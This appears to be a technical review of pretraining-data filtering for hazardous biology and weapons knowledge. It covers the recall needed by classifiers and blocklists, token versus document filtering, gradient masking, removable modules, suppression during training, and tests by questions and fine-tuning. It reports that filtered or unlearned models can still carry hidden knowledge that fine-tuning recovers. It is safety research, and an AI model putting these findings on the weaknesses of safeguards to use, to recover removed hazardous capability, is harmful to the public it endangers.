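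Testing finer categories can reveal smaller gaps but takes more documents. With 100 subtopics, the same guarantee would take about 760 test documents per subtopic, which may be more than exist on a narrow subject. For such subjects, the developer could accept a weaker guarantee, such as 90 percent recall, which takes about 73 documents per subtopic.

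## Raising recall and its cost

If a filter misses its recall target, its developer can run a classifier on more of the corpus, lower the threshold for removing a document, or improve the classifier and its labels. Each option uses more computing power, removes more harmless text, or does both.

### Filters with two stages

O'Brien and colleagues' milder filter runs its classifier only on documents that the blocklist has flagged. This is mainly to save computing power, since the blocklist is a plain text search that takes almost none. A language model proposed the blocklist's terms and checked that each was relevant on its own. The researchers counted each term's occurrences in papers on the unwanted subject and in papers on general biology, and kept the term only if at least 40 percent were in the first group.

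About 91.6 percent of pretraining documents had fewer than two of these terms and were not passed to the classifier. The classifier was ModernBERT-Large, a 395-million-parameter language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labeled documents. Building and running the whole filter took 0.83 percent as much computing power as training the model. About half of that went into generating synthetic examples for the classifier.

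This filter removes a hazardous document only if both stages catch it, so its recall is a product:

R = R₁ × R₂

Here R₁ is the share of hazardous documents that the blocklist flags, and R₂ is the share of those that the classifier then removes. In the earlier example of a 15-trillion-token corpus with 150,000 hazardous documents, a blocklist with 98.2 percent recall misses 2,700 of them, which never reach the classifier. If the classifier catches 98 percent of the rest, it misses about 2,900 more, and total recall is 96.2 percent. Even a perfect classifier would leave those 2,700 in the corpus, more than ten times the limit of 250. To meet the limit, the developer would have to broaden the blocklist, for instance by flagging any document that contains even one listed term, or drop it.

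Without the blocklist, the classifier would have to run on all the pretraining documents, which would take only about 2.6 percent of the training compute. This estimate is scaled up from the 0.2 percent it took to run the classifier on 8.4 percent of the documents. The actual figure is probably lower, because those documents each had two blocklist terms, and such documents tend to be longer than average.

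The relative cost also falls as models grow. Reading a token takes a classifier about two operations per parameter, and training on a token takes a model about six. As a share of training compute, reading the whole corpus once therefore costs roughly

classifier size / (3 × model size)

Running a classifier with 70 billion parameters would take more than three times as much compute as training a 6.9-billion-parameter model, but only 3 percent as much as training a 750-billion-parameter one. If larger models do need filters with higher recall, their developers can at least run better classifiers for a smaller share of the training compute.

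Shilov and colleagues cite this work as an example of imprecise filtering, describing a classifier with 44 percent precision at 98 percent recall that removes over 8 percent of the training data. These figures match the original paper, but they describe the blocklist alone. The 44 percent was also measured on the test set, and precision on the corpus was only about 11 percent. Adding the classifier reduced the loss of data by restoring nearly half of the flagged documents in the science-heavy mix used at the end of training.

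O'Brien and colleagues trained models with every combination of the two filters. The table shows the models' scores on the version of the biology test that hides the answer choices, and on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects. Guessing would score 25 percent on either test.

| Filter on main corpus | Filter on science-heavy mix | Unwanted biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.3% | 44.9% |
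| Blocklist | Blocklist | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 25.2% | 43.2% |

All four filtered models scored close to chance on the unwanted biology, and none lost as much as 2 points on MMLU. Each row is a single model, so differences of a point may be noise. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing so much text did so little damage, and they came to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. But broad exams contain few questions on the harmless virology and immunology that a blocklist removes, so a loss of that knowledge could easily go undetected.

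### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of classifier for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labeled test documents, so they used a language model's answers to harmful and harmless science questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules, did best with an F1 score of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on a whole corpus. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.94.

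They then tried to improve on the small model in two ways. One was to also search for the names of hazardous items and flag a document if either method caught it. This cannot lower recall, but it did not consistently improve the trade-off between safety and usefulness, perhaps because the small model had already caught most of the documents containing those names.

The other was a two-step filter that added Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because real documents differ from their synthetic ones and because a prompt may not capture a subtle definition of harm. The product rule may also explain part of the result. If the second step reviewed only what the first had flagged, it could return hazardous documents to the corpus but not catch any that the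 first had missed.

They chose to use only the small model. Accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so this is the 33 percent reduction in above-chance accuracy. On a full set of biology questions from the same benchmark, O'Brien and colleagues' strict blocklist lowered accuracy from 52.8 to 39.9 percent, a 46 percent reduction by the same measure.

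The two groups' models, subjects and priorities differed, so recall is only one possible reason for the gap. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to err toward removing too much, while Chen and colleagues chose a threshold at which performance did not drop significantly on any of their tests of harmless abilities.

### Lowering the threshold

Lowering the threshold is the simplest way to raise recall, and it needs no new classifier. In the science-heavy mix, O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter removed 2.0 percent of documents at a threshold of 0.5 and 5.0 percent at 0.0105, a difference of about 2.6 million documents out of 89 million.

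The share of the corpus that a filter removes is

prevalence × recall / precision

When recall is close to 100 percent, it has little room to rise, so nearly all the extra cost comes from falling precision. The table shows the effect of raising recall from 98 to 99.8 percent in a corpus of 15 billion documents, 150,000 of them hazardous. The precision figures are illustrative assumptions.

| Recall | Assumed precision | Share of corpus removed | Harmless documents lost per hazardous one removed | Harmless documents lost per extra hazardous one |
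|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1% | 0.1% | 99 | |
| 99.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 199 | 5,600 |
| 99.8% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 999 | 50,000 |
| 99.8% | 0.02% | 5.0% | 4,999 | 270,000 |

The higher recall cuts the number of missed documents from 3,000 to 300. If precision falls to 0.1 percent, the filter removes 135 million more harmless documents to catch 2,700 more hazardous ones. That is 50,000 harmless documents for each additional hazardous one, compared with an average of 999 across all the hazardous documents caught. Precision could be even lower than in the last row. If one document in 100,000 is hazardous, a blocklist that removes 8.4 percent of a corpus has a precision of only about 0.01 percent.

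When a filter wrongly removes 1 percent of a corpus, it removes the harmless documents that most resemble the hazardous ones. If microbiology and related subjects make up 2 percent of the corpus, the filter could remove half of everything the model would have read about them.

A second stage could recover much of this text. Having a 70-billion-parameter model review the 150 million removed documents would take about 0.03 percent of the compute needed to train a 750-billion-parameter model on the corpus. But the reviewer would also need very high recall. If the first stage catches 99.9 percent of hazardous documents, the reviewer must catch 99.9 percent of those to keep total recall at 99.8 percent.

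Some developers might prefer to remove whole neighboring subjects. Shilov and colleagues did this with a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Their weak filter removed articles on biology, and their strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. They then trained each filtered model on biology until it matched the unfiltered model's loss. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million tokens, and the strictly filtered one needed 92 million, only about 8 percent more.

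### Whether large models can spare the text

Rathi and Radford argue that developers of large models can tolerate low precision, so even a poor classifier could work well as a filter if its threshold is very low. Such a filter removes nearly all of the forget domain and much, but not all, of the related harmless text. A sufficiently large model can then learn the harmless subjects from what is left.

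They tested this by training series of models with up to 521 million parameters at different filtering thresholds. Under the more aggressive filters, larger models came closer to the best combination of high loss on medical text and low loss on other text. But those filters also made the models worse at everything. The largest model was also still far smaller than the size at which aggressive filtering is supposed to become worthwhile.

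If a large model can learn biology from half the usual text, it can also learn more from the hazardous documents that the filter missed. Aggressive filtering still helps if it reduces hazardous text by a much larger factor than harmless text, for example 1,000 compared with 2. To do that, the classifier must reliably score hazardous documents higher than harmless ones, which is least certain for unusual hazardous documents.

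*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* gives a reason to value the lost text more highly. The researchers applied five common quality filters to a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, keeping between 2 and 50 percent of it. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as it helped. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered sample, but the smallest, with 15 million, seemed unlikely ever to do so.

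Even documents with their words in random order lowered the larger models' loss on normal text when researchers added them to the training data, possibly because related words, such as "France" and "Paris", still appear together. Similarly, a hazard classifier may not recognize a protocol that faulty text extraction has scrambled, but a large model might still learn from it which reagents belong together.

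The results suggest that a large model loses something when a filter removes harmless documents, even poor ones. How much it loses depends on whether the developer has other text to use instead. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered corpus from a larger pool, so their filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of documents. For a developer with text to spare, the main drawback is the loss of particular subjects. None of the five filters targeted hazardous content, so the results don't show that a hazard filter is unnecessary.

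A developer who has no spare text to replace what the filter removes also has to train on less. Hoffmann and colleagues model the part of the loss that comes from limited data as B/D^β, where D is the amount of training text. With their estimate of 0.28 for β, training on 10 percent less text raises that part by about 3 percent, and training on half as much raises it by about 21 percent. Removing 1 percent of the corpus would therefore have little effect on the loss, but removing 50 percent, the far end of Rathi and Radford's range, would have a large one.

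It may be some time before developers want to train on every document. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* estimates that training on all 240 trillion tokens of a Common Crawl collection would start to beat training on data from a standard quality filter at about 10³⁰ operations. That is around 2,000 times the estimate it cites for the largest training runs.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

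A high-recall filter can also discard less harmless text by removing only part of a document. Suppose a 1,000-token news article contains a 50-token passage with hazardous details. A document filter has to either keep the passage or discard the other 950 tokens, which are harmless, along with it. A token filter that removes the passage and 50 tokens around it discards only 50 harmless tokens.

Short passages can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that picked up some basic French from scraps of it in a few of its English training documents. A document filter would have had to remove many English pages to prevent this.

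To compare the two methods, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with thresholds that removed 3 to 50 percent of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, the models trained with token filtering had lower loss on biology. Token filtering could therefore reach the same effective recall with higher precision.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also filtered medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.03 billion parameters. They used token filtering and document filtering as baselines for another method. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss, compared with no filter, on general web text and on the correct answers to medical and biology questions.

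| Parameters | Filter | General text | Medical answers | Biology answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 521 million | Documents, 20% of tokens | −0.02 | +1.37 | +0.40 |
| 521 million | Tokens, 15% | +0.03 | +2.61 | +0.72 |
| 1.03 billion | Documents, 20% of tokens | −0.02 | +1.27 | +0.44 |
| 1.03 billion | Tokens, 20% | +0.06 | +3.04 | +1.01 |

Token filtering was clearly the stronger filter, since it did about twice as much damage to medical knowledge while removing no more text, but it is less clear that it was more selective. With either method, the loss on medical answers rose about three times as much as the loss on biology answers, and only token filtering raised the loss on general text. However, the general text consisted of documents that the document filter would have kept, which favors that filter. The document filter would also have had to remove more text to match the medical loss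 from token filtering, probably doing more damage to biology knowledge. The sweep by Rathi and Radford is a better test of precision because it compares the methods at equal medical loss.

### Better classifiers and labels

A better classifier can raise recall without lowering precision. Rathi and Radford built several token classifiers and tested them on educational web pages. Whether a word like "virus" is medical depends on the words on both sides of it, so they joined pairs of small language models, one reading forward and the other backward.

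| Classifier | Parameters | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Large, trained on general text | 395 million | 0.812 |
| Small model trained on educational web pages | 65 million | 0.834 |
| Forward and backward pair, same text | 2 × 61 million | 0.880 |
| Same pair, half of the text medical papers | 2 × 61 million | 0.877 |
| Larger pair | 2 × 113 million | 0.885 |
| Largest pair | 2 × 224 million | 0.894 |

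The classifier's design mattered most. Small models built for the task beat a general one several times their size. Adding medical papers to their training text helped slightly on a validation set of mostly papers, but not on the web pages in the table. Making the pair of small models almost four times larger raised the score by only 0.017. The test labels are noisy, so the table may understate the gain from larger classifiers.

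Labels for individual tokens are hard to get. Rathi and Radford took theirs from a sparse autoencoder, which may not have suitable features for a more specialized subject. They also tried having a language model label whole sentences or documents, then gave every token the label of the text around it. Classifiers trained on these coarse labels were only slightly worse, and filters based on them still worked, although the gap between them and filters based on token-level labels widened as models grew.

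They also tested labels from a weak model by training a 13-million-parameter classifier and using its labels to train the largest one. The large classifier did better than the weak one at classifying tokens but worse at classifying whole documents. Token classifiers may therefore be a safer choice when good labels are scarce.

Rathi and Radford labeled data with models far more capable than those they were training, and they warn that such a gap becomes harder to find as models grow. A developer training the most capable model can only use a weaker one to label its data. The weaker model may be good enough for text that openly discusses a weapon, since recognizing a protocol is easier than inventing one, but it is less likely to recognize text whose danger depends on a connection that only the stronger model would make.

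Even a classifier that perfectly identifies text about the forget domain may miss documents that improve a dangerous capability without mentioning that domain. Chen and colleagues, like Rathi and Radford, suggest choosing what to remove by its estimated influence on the model's abilities, which might catch these documents.

### Other languages and code

Like a blocklist, a filter that works only in English has a limit on its recall. In the Common Crawl sample from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a filter for English text kept only 28 percent of the tokens. If 5 percent of hazardous documents are in other languages, a filter that catches 99.8 percent of the English ones and none of the others has 94.8 percent recall. If it also caught 90 percent of the others, its recall would be 99.3 percent, still well short of 99.8 percent.

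Multilingual filters exist, but for other purposes. *WanJuanSiLu* (2025) describes a safety filter for languages with little available text. It combines a list of blocked websites, a multilingual word list and a classifier for pornography, gambling, drugs and violence, which are easier to recognize than technical knowledge. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) used language models to select educational text in 35 languages, and the method also worked in languages it had not been trained on. The developers expect the method to work for other criteria, such as adult content. Filtering hazardous science would be harder, because it requires very high recall and few experts can check the labels in each language.

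Filtering attack code with high recall would also remove much of what a model needs to learn about defense. A defender may check a repair by running the same program an attacker would use to exploit the flaw, and a better classifier can't separate the two uses if the text is identical. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to beneficial ones, and give offensive hacking and defensive security as an example.

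## Limiting what a model learns from missed documents

A developer who can't reach or verify the required recall can try to reduce how much the model learns from each missed document. Researchers have done this by confining the model's knowledge of a subject to one part of the model, which they later delete, and by training the model to get worse at the subject. Both methods still need a classifier, but they might work with lower recall than a filter alone would need.

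### Selective gradient masking

A language model is a stack of similar blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and hidden units, which process the result. Before training a model with selective gradient masking, Shilov and colleagues' method, the developer reserves a few heads and hidden units in every block for the hazardous subject. In their experiments with Spanish, Shilov and colleagues reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units.

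The developer then divides the training text into three groups:

- **Text labeled hazardous.** The whole model predicts this text, but only the reserved parameters learn from it. The training software sets the gradients of all other parameters to zero.
- **Text labeled harmless.** The software switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- **Unlabeled text.** The model trains on this in the ordinary way, and any parameter can change. Most of the corpus is in this group, including the hazardous documents that the classifier missed.

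After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes whatever they have learned.

A filter must either keep or remove a doubtful document, but with this method the developer can leave it unlabeled. Harmless text that the classifier labels hazardous is still mostly wasted, because the developer deletes what the model learned from it.

Masking's protection against missed documents depends on *absorption*, the tendency of unlabeled hazardous text to update mainly the reserved parameters. If missed documents updated all parameters equally, masking would offer little protection against them. Once labeled examples have trained the reserved parameters on a subject, the model also uses those parameters for other text on that subject, so they receive much of the update. The idea comes from *Gradient Routing* (2024), which describes an early example in a model with 303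 million parameters. The researchers confined updates for the token "California" to one dimension of the model's internal signal, and tokens with related meanings became associated with that dimension too.

Shilov and colleagues tested for absorption by switching off masking in a model trained with perfect labels and measuring the gradients that new text produced. Relative to their size, the reserved parameters received much larger updates from Spanish than from English, while the other parameters received updates of similar size from both languages. Update size therefore can't fully explain why so little Spanish remains after deletion, and the researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters too.

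### Measuring leakage

*Leakage* measures how much the part of the model that the developer keeps still learns from missed text. To calculate it, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English text plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded each model's loss on Spanish. They then used these losses to find how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to match a masked model's loss after deletion. Leakage is that amount divided by the amount of Spanish left unlabeled.

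The main example left 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7 percent. For a filter, leakage is always 100 percent, because the model trains on missed text in the ordinary way. A filter would have needed 99.87 percent recall to let through only 965,000 of the 718 million Spanish tokens, while masking achieved the same result with 80 percent recall.

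If λ is the leakage, the formula for the required recall becomes

R ≥ 1 − k/(λeH)

In the earlier example of a 15-trillion-token corpus with 150,000 hazardous documents and a k of 250, a filter needs 99.83 percent recall. A leakage of 0.7 percent would lower the required recall to about 75 percent, and a leakage of 2 percent would lower it to about 92 percent.

These figures may understate leakage. Deleting parameters can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to some tokens, which raises its loss without removing much knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments by adjusting the model's output after training, but they left the correction out of the leakage measurements to make model sizes easier to compare.

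Larger models had lower leakage at every share of unlabeled Spanish, across four sizes from 8 million to 64 million parameters and with a corpus that grew in proportion to the model. At 64 million parameters, leakage was between 0.5 and 2 percent, even with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabeled. Leakage declined with size even though the number of reserved hidden units was fixed, so their share of each block fell from 12.5 to about 3 percent.

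Lower leakage in larger models doesn't necessarily mean that recall can stay the same. If k is constant, leakage has to fall by the same factor as the number of hazardous documents rises, which would mean an eightfold drop between 8 million and 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues report a consistent decline but don't fit a curve that would predict leakage in larger models.

They also compared masking with a filter that catches 99 percent of the Spanish, this time leaving only 1 percent of the Spanish unlabeled. The masked model ended with almost the same loss on Spanish as a model trained with a perfect filter. At the same loss on English, it had a higher loss on Spanish than the model trained with the 99 percent filter. But the masked model learned English more slowly, and its final loss on English was about what the model with the 99 percent filter had reached after 80 percent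 of its training.

In simulations with classifiers of varying quality, masking generally removed more Spanish than filtering unless recall was perfect. Its advantage was greatest when recall was between 40 and 80 percent. Masking harmed English most when the classifier was accurate, so it is most attractive to a developer whose classifier is poor.

Absorption was probably easier in these experiments than it would be for a real hazard. Spanish has a distinctive vocabulary and made up about 60 percent of the tokens, so the reserved parameters had plenty of labeled text to learn from. The researchers also chose the unlabeled text at random, so it resembled the labeled text more closely than a real classifier's misses would. If the labeled examples are all English papers, a German forum post on the same subject may not rely on the reserved parameters, and the rest of the model could learn from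 it.

### Biology on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues ran a test with more realistic labeling errors on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7 percent of the text. They trained their 254-million-parameter model with masking instead of the weak filter, which removes only biology, or the strict one, which also removes neighboring sciences. Wikipedia's topic classifier gave each article a single label, so biology in an article about medicine went unlabeled.

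The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would have needed to reach each model's final loss. A high figure means the model learned little about the subject, and a negative figure means it reached a lower loss than the unfiltered model.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
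| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The masked model learned less biology than either filtered model but kept more of the neighboring sciences than the strictly filtered one. The filtered models did better on other subjects because more text on those subjects replaced what the filters had removed. The masked model performed on those subjects like a model trained with about 5 percent less compute, though the paper elsewhere gives the figure as 6 percent. Results were similar when the researchers removed articles on the military and warfare instead of biology.

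The difference between 96 and 99 percent is somewhat uncertain. The researchers converted losses into compute using a curve fitted to unfiltered models with 34 million to 254 million parameters. The smallest of these took about 2 percent as much compute to train as the largest, so a 99 percent reduction lies outside the range they measured.

In principle, a developer could keep a second copy of the model with the reserved parameters intact and offer it to vetted users, such as biosecurity researchers. But the model trained with the version of masking in the table learned biology poorly even before deletion, with a compute penalty of 85 percent. A looser version reduced that penalty to 30 percent, but the model also retained more biology after deletion, with a penalty of 88 percent instead of 99.

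Shilov and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept. Their models were too small for tests of dangerous capabilities, so all the evidence comes from loss measurements. Biology was also far more common in their corpus than real hazardous content would be.

### Removable modules in larger models

Roland and colleagues tested a related method, GRAM, on models with up to 5 billion parameters. GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every block of the model. In their main experiments, text on a subject always updated that subject's module, but updated the rest of the model only about half the time. They occasionally switched on a random module while training on general text, so that the model would work with or without it. Deleting a module after training removes most of what the model learned about its subject.

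When all the labels were correct, models with deleted modules performed much like filtered models at every size. This shows that the method works in larger models, but not that it tolerates missed documents, because the labeled collections had none.

The evidence on missed documents comes from the 400-million-parameter experiment in which Roland and colleagues hid half the labels. Unlabeled text trained the whole model, including every module. After deletion, the model predicted the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model 60 percent of the way through its training, compared with 85 percent for the filtered model. It was slightly worse on general text, at 96 percent against 99 percent. Absorption is the likely explanation, though the researchers present it as a hypothesis.

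Roland and colleagues ran this test at only one model size, so the evidence that larger models leak less still covers only models of up to 64 million parameters. In a summary of the work, they list non-random label errors, which a real classifier would make, as an open question. They also note that Anthropic hasn't applied the method to its production models.

### Suppression during pretraining

A developer can also use the removed documents to make a subject harder to learn. In DETER, a method that Glarou and Jaggi tested, a filter first removes the documents that a classifier ranks as most medical, up to 20 percent of all tokens. The model trains normally on the rest, but after every 50 steps it takes one step to raise its loss on the most medical of the removed documents, a set that makes up 5 percent of the original corpus.

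To test how well this worked, they fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, until it predicted unseen papers as well as an unfiltered model did before fine-tuning. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions. For the unlearning column, they took the model trained with document filtering and tried to remove its remaining medical knowledge after pretraining.

| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then unlearning | DETER |
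|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required about 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering alone, up from 3 times at the smallest. Its side effects were modest. Loss on general text was 0.01 higher than for the unfiltered model, and loss on the correct answers to biology questions was 0.59 higher, compared with 0.44 for document filtering.

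The protection is weak in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining tokens, so anyone who can fine-tune the model could train on that many. The test design may be partly responsible. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so a model fine-tuned on PubMed could catch up partly by learning how research papers are written. In the Wikipedia test, the fine-tuning text came from the same source as the pretraining text, and filtered models needed at least 85 million tokens of biology to catch up.

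Medical questions are less sensitive to the style of research papers. On these questions, the DETER models stayed behind those trained with document filtering until the end of fine-tuning, but their advantage over models trained with token filtering had disappeared by then.

DETER can't directly counteract a document that its classifier misses. The model trains on that document as usual, and the suppression steps never use it. Suppression helps with missed documents only if its effect spreads to them from the flagged ones. The effect does spread somewhat, since suppressing web documents also made the models worse at PubMed papers and exam questions.

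Another hint comes from an experiment without any filter, in which suppression made a 113-million-parameter model harder to fine-tune even though the model also trained normally on all the medical text. Combining suppression with filtering worked much better, and Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a larger model might have enough capacity to learn the subject despite suppression. They didn't systematically vary classifier quality, so nobody knows how much recall DETER needs. Low precision may also do more harm than it does with a filter alone, because DETER can remove a harmless document from normal training and also train the model against it.

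### Testing a finished model with questions

Whichever method a developer uses, the finished model may reveal knowledge that came from missed documents. The simplest check is to ask it questions. For example, O'Brien and colleagues used a biology test from WMDP, a public benchmark that covers harmless knowledge related to dangerous work.

A narrow gap in the filter is easy to miss with a broad test. Suppose the filter missed everything on one of 100 subtopics, and the model answers 80 percent of questions on that subtopic correctly instead of the 25 percent expected from guessing. On a test of 1,000 questions spread evenly across the subtopics, this would raise its score by about half a percentage point, which is less than the 1.4 points by which luck typically moves the score of a model that is guessing. The difference would be obvious on a test of 50 questions about that subtopic alone.

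Developers should therefore write some questions from the missed documents they find when measuring recall. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model learned from those documents, because the model may have inferred it from ordinary science. Asking the same questions of a model trained without the documents would help separate the two explanations.

Question sets can show that a model has certain knowledge, but a low score doesn't rule out that the model has it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a hidden ability can get the same score as one without it. A model may have learned a fact but be unable to use it to answer a particular kind of question.

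These tests should also run without search tools or reference documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. That ability is a risk, but it doesn't show whether the filter missed documents.

### Testing a finished model with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can reveal knowledge that a model doesn't show when questioned, because a model usually relearns something faster than it learns it the first time. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to match medical terms with their identifiers in a database. The model learned pairs more accurately if it already had some latent knowledge of them, and the more it had, the fewer training passes it needed.

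If a filtered model reaches an unfiltered model's level after very little fine-tuning, it may have already learned much of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models that resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the unwanted biology, more than ten times as much as models protected only by later safety training could withstand. This resistance suggests that the filtered models had little hidden knowledge of the subject as a whole, but they could still have learned individual facts from missed documents.

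Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that nobody knows how many fine-tuning steps a model with no knowledge of the subject would need, so we can't tell from the number of steps whether fine-tuning revealed old knowledge or taught new knowledge. Training a control model with every known document removed would provide a comparison, but the difference could be small. In the Wikipedia test, the weakly filtered model needed only slightly less fine-tuning than the strictly filtered one, even though it had trained on the neighboring sciences.

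Comparisons across model sizes also need care because Roland and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same amount of text, about 500,000 tokens per subject. That was 22 percent of the tokens on each subject in their smallest unfiltered model's pretraining data, but only 0.2 percent for the largest. Larger filtered models recovered less of their lost performance, which Roland and colleagues say is partly to be expected when the amount of fine-tuning text is fixed.

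Slow relearning can also mean that a method has made fine-tuning harder without removing the knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether DETER models know less about medicine or organize what they know differently. The masked Wikipedia model needed as much fine-tuning to catch up as the strictly filtered one. But Shilov and colleagues also compared it with a weakly filtered model that was equally good at general subjects. The masked model's biology loss fell faster at first, and then both models improved along a similar path. They conclude that masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

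A high loss before fine-tuning is even less reliable. In one version of DETER, ordinary training and suppression shared the running averages that control the size of parameter updates. At 113 million parameters, sharing them raised the loss on PubMed by 11, compared with 0.5 when the averages were separate. But nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and both versions needed about the same number of tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model.

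Deeb and Roger propose a way to test whether a model already has some knowledge without teaching it the answers. They split unrelated facts into two groups, fine-tune the model on one, and test it on the other. If the facts are independent, fine-tuning on the first group can't teach the model the second, so an improvement on the second group shows that the model already had that knowledge. They applied the test to models that had undergone unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. The models recovered at least 88 percent of their original accuracy on facts from pretraining, which means that unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

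A developer could adapt this test to missed documents by collecting facts that appear only in them, fine-tuning the model on some and testing it on the rest. Facts that appear nowhere in the corpus would control for guessing. The facts have to be specific and unrelated to each other, so Deeb and Roger had to remove overlapping questions from WMDP before using it. The test covers only missed documents that the developer has already found. If an audit finds 16, the test can show whether the model learned the facts in those 16, but it would not cover a subtopic that both the filter and the audit overlooked.
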